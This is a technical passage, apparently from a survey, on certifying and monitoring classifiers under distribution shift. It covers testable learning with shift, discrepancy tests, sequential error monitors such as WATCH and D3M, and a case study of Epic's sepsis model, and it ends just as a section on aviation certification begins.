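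The bound is usually far too loose. Small drifts in many measurements add up in the total variation distance, even when the rule ignores most of those measurements. Suppose each input consists of 100 independent Gaussian measurements with variance 1, and the mean of each rises by 0.1. The total variation distance is then 0.38, so the bound allows an error rate of 8% to rise to 46%. But if the labels and the rule both depend on only one of the measurements, and the labels depend on it in the same way as before, the error rate can rise by at most 4 percentage points, which is the distance for that measurement alone.

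The distance is also hard to estimate. Estimating it for even 100 yes-or-no features requires roughly 10^21 samples, and for continuous measurements no finite number is enough. P and Q also include the labels, which nobody has for the deployment cases.

### Changes that unlabeled data cannot reveal

A distribution of labeled examples consists of the input distribution and the relation between inputs and labels. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) defines a *covariate shift* as a change in the input distribution alone. The hospitals would face one if they began to treat older patients. If the panel instead adopted a guideline that makes small nodules urgent, the relation between inputs and labels would change, because the same scans would get different labels.

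Under a pure covariate shift, the distance between P and Q equals the distance between their input distributions, so unlabeled data are enough in principle to estimate it. They are not enough if the relation between inputs and labels also changes. The rule was wrong on 8% of cases in 2026. If the 2027 scans follow exactly the same distribution as the 2026 scans, but the panel labels 5% of cases the opposite way from how it would have in 2026, comparing the scans cannot show whether the rule's error rate has changed.

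| Cases with reversed labels | Error rate in 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 5%, all among the rule's mistakes | 3% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 12.2% |
| 5%, all among its correct predictions | 13% |

The unlabeled scans have the same distribution in every row, so testing them can't distinguish the rows. The last two rows violate the hospitals' specification, which allows a rise of up to 2 points.

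### A learner that may reject the deployment data

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, extended the idea of a tester-learner pair to two distributions. Their algorithm receives labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs. It either rejects or returns a classifier h, and it must meet two conditions:

- *Soundness*. With probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm returns a classifier h, the deployment error of h is at most ψ(λ) + ε.
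- *Completeness*. If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here ψ is a fixed function, such as a multiple of λ. The quantity λ is the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule f in the class achieves:

λ = min over f of [ training error of f + deployment error of f ].

If one halfspace misclassifies 3% of last year's students and 4% of this year's, and no other halfspace has a lower total error, then λ is 7%.

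The definition assumes nothing about the deployment inputs, but it fixes the distribution of the training inputs, usually as a Gaussian. The algorithm doesn't have to check that the training inputs follow this distribution. Klivans and colleagues explain that for some halfspaces a single-distribution test could also check this.

The term λ cannot be removed from the guarantee. Suppose a halfspace f labels the training data perfectly, and the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. If f also labels the deployment data perfectly, then λ = 0, and the algorithm must accept and return a rule that almost always agrees with f. Now suppose every deployment label is the opposite of what f predicts. The algorithm receives the same kind of data, so it returns the same kind of rule, which is wrong almost every time. Every rule is wrong about each input in exactly one of the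 two distributions, so λ = 1, and a guarantee such as λ/2 + ε would be false. Klivans and colleagues call this case contrived, but the argument also applies when fewer labels are reversed. If 5% are reversed, λ is at least 5%.

A covariate shift can also make λ large. Suppose a drug helps only at doses between 40 and 90 mg. Training doses were spread evenly from 20 to 60 mg, and deployment doses are spread evenly from 80 to 100 mg. The relation between dose and benefit is the same in both groups. A rule that predicts a benefit above 40 mg is perfect on the training doses, and one that predicts a benefit below 90 mg is perfect on the deployment doses. But there is no single threshold rule whose training and deployment errors add up to less than 50%.

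Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ cannot generally be estimated without deployment labels. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to argue that λ is small. The hospitals could point out that the panel still has the same members and follows the same guideline, and that no known disease looks different in the new patients.

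Even when λ = 0, this problem is harder than ordinary learning because the deployment inputs have no labels. In ordinary learning, with a single distribution and a perfect rule in the class, a user can check any candidate rule on fresh labeled cases. Without deployment labels, learning monotone rules or convex sets in sufficiently high dimension d takes at least 2^(0.04d) examples from one of the two distributions, or about a trillion for 1,000 features.

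### Discrepancy

The usual way to bound deployment error comes from *domain adaptation*, the study of how to carry a model from one distribution to another. For any classifier h,

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + disc(h).

The *discrepancy* disc(h) is the largest increase, over all rules f in the class, in how often h and f disagree on deployment inputs compared with training inputs.

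To prove the bound, let f* be the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a deployment case, either f* is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most disc(h) more often in deployment than in training, and in training they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its training error plus disc(h) plus λ, where λ is the sum of f*'s training and deployment errors.

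Discrepancy doesn't use labels, and it ignores differences between the two sets of inputs that don't affect disagreements between h and the class. But it can be hard to compute because it requires a search over all f. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) prove in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an older version, which compares all pairs of rules in the class, is NP-hard to compute for halfspaces in the worst case, even if the task is only to distinguish a value near 0 from a value near 1. They avoid this by keeping h fixed and considering only rules f that could still be the right one after training. They call the result *localized discrepancy*.

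### A test for rules with several conditions

One of their tests applies to intersections of halfspaces, which predict yes only if several weighted sums all pass their thresholds. Suppose a student qualifies for an advanced course if an algebra score and a geometry score, each a weighted sum of grades, are both high enough. Assume that some rule f of this form labels the students in both years perfectly, that neither answer is very rare, and that last year's grades are Gaussian after suitable scaling. The teacher trains a rule h of the same form that disagrees with f on only a tiny share γ of last year's distribution. The test then uses this year's unlabeled grades.

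1. *Measure the spread.* Compute the average product of every pair of features and arrange these averages in a matrix. Reject if its largest eigenvalue, which is the largest average squared projection in any direction, exceeds a fixed limit.
2. *Count students near each boundary.* For each of the two boundaries of h, compute the share of students within a small distance ρ of it. Reject if either share exceeds 3Cρ, where C is a limit on how dense the data may be along any direction. For a standard Gaussian C is about 0.4, so with ρ = 0.02 the limit is 2.4%. Gaussian inputs would put at most 1.6% there.
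3. *Otherwise, accept h.*

Acceptance is safe because h and f can disagree only about students who are far from the center or close to a boundary of h. Suppose they disagreed about some other student x. Then h would make the same prediction throughout a small ball around x. But f would make the same prediction as it does for x on a substantial part of that ball, because the region where f predicts yes is convex. If x lies outside this region, a flat boundary separates x from it, so at least half of the ball is also outside. If x lies inside, the region also contains a larger ball, since yes answers aren't rare. By convexity, it contains the cone that joins x to the larger ball, and the tip of this cone fills part of the small ball. So h and f would disagree on a substantial part of the small ball. That part has probability above γ under the Gaussian, which contradicts the accuracy of h in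 training.

The two checks limit how many of this year's students are far out and how many are near a boundary, so together they limit the error of h. The argument holds for each point separately, so the test is valid for any deployment distribution.

The test runs in polynomial time, but it requires an extremely accurate h. Gaussian training data contain almost nothing far from the center, so γ must be tiny to rule out disagreements there. With the constants in the proof, certifying an error of 10% for two boundaries requires γ below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Replacing the eigenvalue check with a comparison of moments up to degree 8 relaxes this to about 10⁻⁷⁰, which is still too small to achieve in practice. The constants could surely be improved, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a training time for the eigenvalue version that grows exponentially in 1/ε.

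A single halfspace through the origin is much easier. Suppose one such halfspace labels both years perfectly, there are 100 features, and training has found its direction to within 0.005. Klivans and colleagues define a disagreement region, the set of inputs on which two directions this close to the trained one could give different answers. A typical Gaussian input is in this region if it lies within about 0.05 of the boundary, as about 4% of such inputs do. The user counts the share of deployment inputs in the region. If it is also 4%, the deployment error is at most 4% plus sampling error, whatever the deployment distribution. Finding the direction this precisely takes about 60,000 training examples, ignoring constants.

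When no rule is perfect, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use a more computationally demanding test. It computes the average of h(x) times each product of features up to some degree, where h(x) is +1 or −1. For instance, the average of h(x)·x₁ shows whether the gap in first grades between predicted passes and predicted fails has stayed the same. The test rejects if any of these averages, or any ordinary moment, differs too much from its value in training. It works because the probability that h and f disagree is (1 − E[h(x)f(x)])/2. If f has sandwiching polynomials, replacing f with a polynomial in this formula changes its value only slightly, and the formula then contains only averages that the test has checked. The classifier h can be of any kind, including a neural network, since only the rules it is compared with need sandwiching polynomials.

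### Accepting harmless differences

The basic definition requires acceptance only when the two input distributions are identical. The distributions for two years of students never are, so an algorithm could meet the definition and still reject every real dataset. Identical distributions are also not always best for learning. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* shows that some classes of rules can be learned from a training distribution that differs from the test distribution, but not when the two are identical.

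Moment matching is especially sensitive to rare extreme values. Suppose this year's grades follow last year's Gaussian distribution, except that in 0.1% of records a clerical error set one particular grade to 10 standard deviations above the mean. The fourth moment of that grade rises from 3 to about 13, so the test rejects this year's data. But the total variation distance between the two years' distributions is 0.001, so if the labels relate to the grades as before, the errors can raise any rule's error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

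*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) replaces equality of moments with an upper limit. For every polynomial p of degree at most k, the average of p(x)² on the deployment data must not exceed a fixed multiple of its average in training. This multiple can be large if the sandwiching polynomials are close enough together in training. For example, if the average squared gap between them is 100 times smaller in training than it needs to be, it can grow a hundredfold on the deployment data and still be small enough.

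If the data exceed the limit, the algorithm removes outliers instead of rejecting at once:

1. Discard any input on which some polynomial, scaled to have an average square of at most 1 in training, is enormous.
2. Among these scaled polynomials, find the one with the largest average square on the remaining deployment inputs. Stop if this average is below the limit.
3. Otherwise, find a cutoff above which deployment inputs are many times more common than training inputs, remove the deployment inputs above it, and return to step 2.

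In the example, the polynomial x⁴ − 6x² + 3 can be used to detect the faulty grades. The average of its square is 24 for a Gaussian and about 88,000 when the faulty grades are included. Values of 10 almost never occur in the training data, so the procedure can remove the records with faulty grades and keep nearly all the others.

The share of deployment inputs that the procedure removes is at most a constant times the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions, plus ε/2. Goel, Shetty and colleagues use this bound to build testers that reject only if the procedure removes too many inputs, and so accept any shift up to a distance of order ε. For halfspaces and Gaussian training inputs in d dimensions, the running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), the same as for testers without this tolerance.

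This corrects the oversensitivity but does little more. A covariate shift at distance ε can raise the error by at most ε, so the simple bound already shows that the tolerated shifts are harmless. The small drift in 100 measurements, at distance 0.38, is well outside the tolerated range. The boundary test can accept this drift because it accepts any inputs whose fourth moments and densities stay below fixed limits in every direction, and the drifted measurements qualify if the limit on fourth moments is at least 10. It can also accept data with several clusters or heavy tails, even though such data are far from Gaussian.

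### Abstaining on single cases

Rejecting a whole dataset can be wasteful. Suppose 10% of next year's scans come from a new type of scanner and the rest resemble the old ones. The hospitals would prefer to send the unfamiliar scans to radiologists and use the rule on the others. *PQ learning*, a learning model introduced in 2020, allows this. Its classifier may abstain on individual inputs, but on no more than a small share η of the training distribution. With the method of Goel, Shetty and colleagues, the abstention rate at deployment is at most about (1 + η/2) times the total variation distance, plus η/4. With η = 5%, that is less than 12% of the scans in this example.

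Their algorithm uses the same removal of outliers to decide when to abstain. At an abstention rate of η, its error on deployment cases is of order λ/η, plus ε, so abstaining less often weakens the guarantee. If λ is 1% and the constants are ignored, an abstention rate of 10% gives an error of 10%, plus ε. In general, no PQ learner can keep both the error and the abstention rate much below √λ. When no rule is perfect, the hospitals would therefore have to accept more errors or more abstentions in exchange for deciding case by case. Klivans and colleagues showed that a PQ learner can always serve as a learner that rejects whole datasets. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the two models as equivalent, as its title states.

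### Smaller certified errors

For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs and arbitrary labels, the certified error has fallen considerably since 2023. In the table, opt is the lowest training error of any halfspace.

| Method | Certified deployment error | If λ = 2% and opt = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Moment matching (2023) | 32λ + ε | 64% + ε |
| Discrepancy testing (2024) | λ + opt + ε | 3% + ε |
| Shift multiaccuracy (2026) | λ + ε | 2% + ε |

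Stavropoulos introduced *shift multiaccuracy*, a condition on h that involves no deployment labels. It requires that, for every rule f in the class, the rate at which h disagrees with f on deployment inputs is at most the training error of f plus ε. Applying this to f* gives the bound, because the deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of f* plus the rate at which h and f* disagree on deployment inputs, and that rate is at most the training error of f* plus ε.

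Choosing the rule with the lowest training error isn't enough. Suppose the teacher's two best halfspaces were each wrong about 8% of last year's students, but about different students, so they disagree on 16%. This year the grades have the same distribution, and the labels follow the second halfspace exactly, so λ is 8%. If the teacher picked the first halfspace, its error this year is 16%. A rule that chooses between the two at random whenever they disagree has an error of 8%, whichever halfspace the labels follow.

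Stavropoulos also shows that Rademacher complexity determines how many examples this kind of learning needs, up to the same squared gap as in tests of fooling distance. Computation remains a problem because the running time for halfspaces is still d^Õ(1/ε²), and statistical-query algorithms need at least d^Ω(1/ε). At ε = 0.05, even the lower bound has an exponent of order 20.

Networks can be easier than halfspaces in this respect, because their outputs change smoothly. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a fully polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which predict a number instead of a class. The algorithm requires that the training inputs are bounded and that polynomials of those inputs don't have heavy tails, but assumes nothing about the deployment inputs.

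### Experiments

As with the single-distribution pairs, no one seems to have published trials of these testers on real data. The closest experiments are in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which uses a different method. The method separates changes in the population from changes in how software produces the features, applies both to old, labeled data, and measures how the model would perform. For example, if a hospital's software began to round ages to the nearest ten, one could round the ages of the 2026 patients and recompute the error.

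The experiments use fifteen datasets, twelve of them from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data. In controlled settings, treating the two kinds of change separately generally gave better estimates of both current performance and how much a repair would help. Unlike the testers, the method has no worst-case guarantee. It also takes its labels from the old data, so for the hospitals' scans with reversed labels it would estimate an error of 8% in every row of the table.

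## Monitoring a deployed model's error over time

After the hospitals start using their rule, radiologists will eventually label some of the new scans, and the hospitals can use those labels to check whether the error rate has risen. They can't tell from the inputs alone, because input changes of similar size can have opposite effects on error. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of an income classifier trained on survey data from California, where its error rate is 17.1%. The average inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate is 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

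Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed monitoring the error itself. Their test raises an alarm only when the data show that error has risen by more than the user will tolerate, and not for harmless shifts.

### Why repeated audits raise false alarms

If the hospitals repeated their January audit every day with fresh patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would grow with each test. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the daily results are independent, and the model's error rate never changes, that chance is 51% after two weeks and 79% after 30 days.

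If each test pools all the patients so far, successive tests share data, so false alarms still accumulate, but more slowly than with independent tests. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that a standard 5% test, repeated at equal intervals on growing data, has a 19% chance of raising a false alarm within 10 tests and a 32% chance within 50, and that a false alarm is certain if testing continues indefinitely. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 observations, monitoring each continuously with a test designed for a 10% false-alarm rate. The actual rate quickly passed 10%.

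One correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the days. If day i gets a share proportional to 1/i², the test on day 30 is allowed a false-alarm probability of only about 0.003%. This correction is valid but stricter than necessary, because it ignores the overlap between the tests. In the simulations, the corrected error bounds were looser than bounds designed for continuous use.

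### An error bound that holds at all times

The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas has three steps. With the hospitals' 8% error on 10,000 test patients and their tolerance of 2 percentage points, it works as follows:

1. *Bound the old error from above.* Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 9.4%, with a 2.5% risk that the true rate is higher.
2. *Bound the new error from below.* After each labeled patient, compute a lower limit on the deployment error. The probability that this limit is ever above the true rate, at any time, must be at most 2.5%.
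3. *Compare.* Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds 9.4% + 2% = 11.4%.

If the error rate is within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the two limits is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the hospitals check.

One way to get the lower limit is to bet against each candidate error rate m, as in the tests for the mean of nonnegative values. After each patient, the gambler's capital changes by a factor of 1 + λ(z − m), where z is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is at most m, the capital reaches 40 times its starting value with probability at most 2.5%, by Ville's inequality. The lower limit is the smallest m for which the capital has never reached that level.

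The time to an alarm depends heavily on how far the error has risen. With each patient, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by at most the KL divergence between the new error rate and 11.4%. The table gives the resulting delays for the best bet size, assuming the error rate has been high since monitoring began.

| New error rate | Labeled patients before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 13% | about 2,900 |
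| 16% | about 380 |
| 20% | about 120 |

The betting limit assumes a constant error rate. If the rate drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another limit, which applies to the average error rate since monitoring began and assumes only that patients are independent. This average responds slowly to a late change. Suppose the rule is wrong about 8% of the first 10,000 patients and about 16% of those who follow. The average doesn't pass 11.4% until about 7,200 more patients have arrived, and the test needs some time beyond that.

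Starting a new test at every patient solves this problem but weakens the guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ patients, but the probability of ever raising one is no longer limited to δ. For δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average is only 20 patients. To guarantee an average of 100,000, the hospitals would need δ = 0.00001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same task, and its expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises in error.

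In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed corrupted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones and tolerated a 10-point rise in error. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently caused an alarm, although to a person it is arguably the mildest of the corruptions. In another experiment, a network gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and they tolerated a 5-point drop in how often the set contained the right label. Only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

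They also tried conformal test martingales on simulated shifts. When a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 points came after only 100 unshifted examples, few of the martingales detected it. When the shift was present from the start, the martingales did not grow at all. Slow drifts produced similar results whether or not they were harmful, so the size of a martingale was a poor indicator of how harmful a shift was.

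### Tracking the current error rate

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the assumption that, given everything observed so far, the probability of a mistake on the next case never exceeds a fixed limit. The limit applies at every moment, instead of on average. The test doesn't assume independent cases or any particular kind of shift, but it needs a label for every case.

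Their monitor is a single gambler of the kind described above. With a limit of 10% and λ = 1, each mistake multiplies the capital by 1.9 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.9. If the error rate is 20%, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 68 patients. If the error rate is 8%, the capital shrinks by about 4.5% per patient. This monitor is therefore slow to detect a late change, as are the standard conformal martingales.

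Timans and colleagues reduce these losses by adjusting λ to past errors. Their formula sets λ to zero while the average past error is below the limit, which protects the capital but delays the first bet after a change. They therefore suggest using only recent observations, and warn that a short window can increase false alarms. If the window also drops old bets from the capital, Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms over the whole period.

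The three experiments used a 10% error limit and a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%. In the first, an outlier detector for photographs received a growing share of images from a different dataset. In the second, a classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images labeled land use in the next five. The third used about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine as its compressor wore out. A plain running average of the errors reacted quickly but raised too many false alarms. In the first two experiments, the gambler's capital balanced speed and false alarms better than the other methods tested.

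### Making a few labels go further

Radiologists can't label every scan, but another AI model can give a provisional label. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many provisional labels with a few real ones.

Suppose a second model reads 1,500 new scans and disagrees with the hospitals' rule on 14% of them. The panel reads another 100, chosen at random. On those 100, the second model disagrees with the rule 12% of the time and the panel 9%. The second model's figure is 3 points too high on these scans, so the corrected estimate is 14% − 3% = 11%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is inaccurate, because the panel's labels correct its bias. It also varies less than an estimate based on the 100 scans alone, provided the second model is accurate enough.

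Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and keep the test's false-alarm guarantee. In their main experiments, each time step had one labeled case and 15 unlabeled ones, and they allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, five times the hospitals' limit.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with provisional labels | Alarm with real labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
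| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The delay fell by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. Better provisional labels shortened it more. In the language-model task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labeling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. The measured false-alarm rate in that task stayed below its 15% target throughout.

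A drawback of relying on provisional labels is that a corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, so the test must allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues use past data to choose how much weight the provisional labels get. When the labeling model was inaccurate, this made their method about as fast as using real labels alone, while a fixed weight could make it slower.

### Using the inputs to decide when to buy labels

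Cao's method is for users who can label only a small share of cases. A change in the average of the unlabeled inputs triggers intensive labeling. An alarm depends only on those labels, because an input shift doesn't prove harm.

If the hospitals label one scan in 100 at regular intervals, a change just after one label goes unobserved for the next 99 scans. Cao proves that no rule that chooses labels from past labels alone can avoid this cost. If b is the share of cases the user can label and A sets the strictness of the test, the worst-case delay is at least about

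log A / KL + 1/b.

Here KL is the divergence between the new error rate and the limit. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even when every case is labeled, and the second is the wait for the next label. When Gaussian inputs shift along with the error, the input-triggered rule removes the second term. While the error stays within the limit, the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. With A = 1,000,000, that is at most 5% over 50,000 cases.

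The table shows results for the income classifier, with 500 simulated streams per setting. In the last two columns, the error rose without any change in the inputs, and each stream ended 200,000 cases after the rise.

| Share of labels | Delay after a harmful input shift, input-triggered | Delay of the best label-only rule | Missed by the input-triggered rule if inputs don't change | Missed by a combined rule |
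|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,063–2,030 cases | 3.4–3.6 times as long | 153 of 500 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1,131–2,118 | 5.7–5.9 times | 316 of 500 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12–13 times | 458 of 500 | 4 |

The combined rule also uses past labels to decide when to request new ones, so it can detect changes that don't affect the inputs. These savings are much larger than the theorem guarantees. In a separate simulation, the extra delay of label-only rules was 33 to 39 times 1/b, so better label-only rules might narrow the gap.

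The budget limits labeling only while the inputs look like the original ones. In DC, the input-triggered rule led to requests for more than 99.7% of all labels, even though the classifier had become more accurate. A hospital using such a rule could use up its radiologists' time investigating a change that improved accuracy.

### Monitoring without labels

Without labels, a monitor has to infer errors from the model's behavior, for instance by flagging predictions with high uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues review one such method, from a 2025 paper by Schirmer and colleagues. For zero-one loss, it estimates a lower limit on the error rate by taking the share of cases flagged after deployment and subtracting the share that were flagged but correct in the original data. The limit is valid only if the share of cases that are flagged but correct after deployment does not exceed its original level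 plus the share that are wrong but unflagged.

Suppose the hospitals' rule originally falsely flagged 6% of scans, and the new scans are equally easy but come from a scanner that makes the model less confident. The error rate is still 8%.

| | Original scans | New scanner | New disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged but correct | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Flagged and wrong | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong but not flagged | 4% | 3% | 15% |
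| True error rate | 8% | 8% | 19% |
| Supposed lower limit | 4% | 19% | 4% |

With the new scanner, the condition fails and the supposed lower limit on the error rate is more than twice the true rate. A false alarm is then almost certain, whatever probability the theorem states. With the new disease, the condition holds, so the limit is valid. But the model makes its new mistakes with high confidence, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the error more than doubles. This method also raised no alarm in the image experiment where the other two methods raised alarms at steps 760 and 800.

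Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between plausible models instead. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. *Train* a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over predictions, from which the monitor can draw many alternative predictions.
2. *Calibrate* on batches of held-out inputs. For each batch, draw many complete sets of alternative predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual answers.
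3. *Monitor* by computing the same number for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is above, say, 90% of the recorded values.

The monitor needs neither new labels nor the original training data. The table shows the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected at different batch sizes and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Dataset | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
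| A newly collected set of photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring, did better than D3M in six of the nine cases. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease with 50 inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year batches. The model's accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

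The 10% false-alarm rate applies to a single batch. With twelve independent monthly batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%, so D3M has the same problem as a repeated audit unless the user corrects for it.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, since unlabeled inputs can't reveal a change in it. Under this assumption, if error has risen, some accurate rule must disagree with the model more than before. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude the converse, that increased disagreement implies increased error, if disagreement has grown by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two input distributions and ε is the permitted training error. But the probability of any event, including disagreement, can grow by at most κ, so this condition can hold only in the trivial case where κ and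 ε are both zero. A D3M alarm is a good reason to collect labels, but this argument doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

### Adapting to mild shifts with WATCH

An ordinary conformal test martingale raises an alarm about any shift it detects, even one that makes prediction easier. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) modifies the martingale so that it adapts to mild changes in the inputs, by weighting the calibration examples when computing each p-value.

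Suppose half the calibration patients are young and half are old, and the model makes larger errors on old patients. After deployment, 80% of patients are young, but the model is as accurate as before for each age group. The new errors are smaller on average than the calibration errors, so ordinary p-values are too often large. If every error on an old patient is larger than every error on a young one, a gambler who uses the betting function 1 + (p − 0.5) typically reaches a capital of 20 after 27 patients. WATCH would give young calibration patients a weight of 1.6 and old ones a weight of 0.4. The p-values are then uniform again because the weighted calibration data have the same age mix as the new patients.

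WATCH also runs an ordinary martingale on the inputs alone. When it detects a shift, WATCH starts to adapt the weights. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated patients whose risk of sepsis depends on age, averaging over 20 runs:

- With a mild shift toward younger patients, the input martingale grew and the weights adapted, so WATCH raised no alarm.
- With a shift to patients much older than those in the training data, WATCH raised an alarm. Weights can't correct for an age group that the calibration data don't contain.
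- When the relation between age and sepsis changed, WATCH raised an alarm but the input martingale stayed low, which pointed to the cause.

Prinster and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing methods on real datasets. They argue that monitors of average error tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly than conformal martingales. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that monitors of average error were faster for sharp shifts early in deployment, so which approach is faster depends on when and how the data change.

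The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the user estimates the weights correctly. If the estimate in the age example were 60% young patients instead of 80%, the gambler would still reach 20 after about 47 patients, although the model had not become worse for anyone. Earlier versions of the paper also left a necessary condition, called bag sufficiency, out of the theorem. Prinster and colleagues say the omission did not affect the practical and experimental claims.

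### Conditions behind the false-alarm limits

The table lists the conditions under which each monitor's stated limit on false alarms holds. The four monitors that track error directly also need a bounded loss.

| Monitor | Labels | Main condition for the false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | A representative sample | Independent cases, and a baseline sample from the original distribution |
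| Timans and colleagues | Every case | Labels show the true loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few at each step | Labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same distribution |
| Cao | Chosen by the monitor | The choice doesn't depend on the current case |
| D3M | None | New inputs have the same distribution as the held-out ones; tested once |
| WATCH | Every case | Correct weights for the shift |

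Late labels delay every real alarm but don't cause more false ones. If the panel takes 30 days to read a scan and the hospitals see 500 patients a day, the rule handles 15,000 patients after a change before the first of their labels arrives.

Selective labels are more dangerous because they can break the guarantee. Suppose the hospitals learn about every mistake through complaints but confirm only a third of the correct predictions. If the true error rate is 8%, about 21% of the labeled cases are mistakes, so an error monitor with a limit of 11.4% will almost certainly raise a false alarm.

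Selection can also hide a real problem. Suppose the rule marks 20% of scans as urgent, and radiologists promptly read only those. If the error rate among the other scans doubles from 8% to 16%, the overall rate rises to 14.4%, but the monitored rate stays at 8%. Collecting more data from urgent scans would not reveal the increase. The hospitals could avoid both problems by choosing some patients at random and having the panel label all of them, which makes the sampling condition true by construction.

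### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, built a model to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. The company developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three US health systems from 2013 to 2015. Many hospitals adopted the model before anyone had published a thorough independent test.

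Wong, Otles and colleagues published such a test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

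| | Epic's figures | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Sepsis cases without an alert (threshold of 6) | – | 67% |
| Hospitalizations with an alert (threshold of 6) | – | 18% |

Only about 12% of the hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis.

A difference in what counted as a successful prediction seems to explain much of the gap. Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from up to three hours afterward, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. The model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection. A high score at that point may be accurate but comes too late to serve as a warning. The definition of the loss was therefore probably the first clause of the hospitals' specification to fail. Michigan's patients may also have differed from those in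 Epic's data, but the published figures don't show how much that added to the gap.

A test of exchangeability started on the model's first day in Michigan would probably have missed the problem, because it would have compared Michigan patients only with each other. An error monitor could have detected it if the hospital had labeled a random sample of patients, counted only alerts issued before sepsis began, and set a fixed limit on the share of missed cases. The labels would still have needed care, because an alert that leads to early treatment may prevent sepsis and then look like a false alarm.

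In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but each hospital still has to check whether its later patients resemble the ones in its training data.

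## Assumptions as certification requirements in aviation

Hospitals could adopt Epic's sepsis model without waiting for an independent test, but a regulator has to approve safety-related aircraft equipment before it flies. In Europe that regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It expects a manufacturer that wants to use a neural network to state in advance which conditions the network is meant for, and to show why its test results should carry over to those conditions.

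### The two projects with Daedalean

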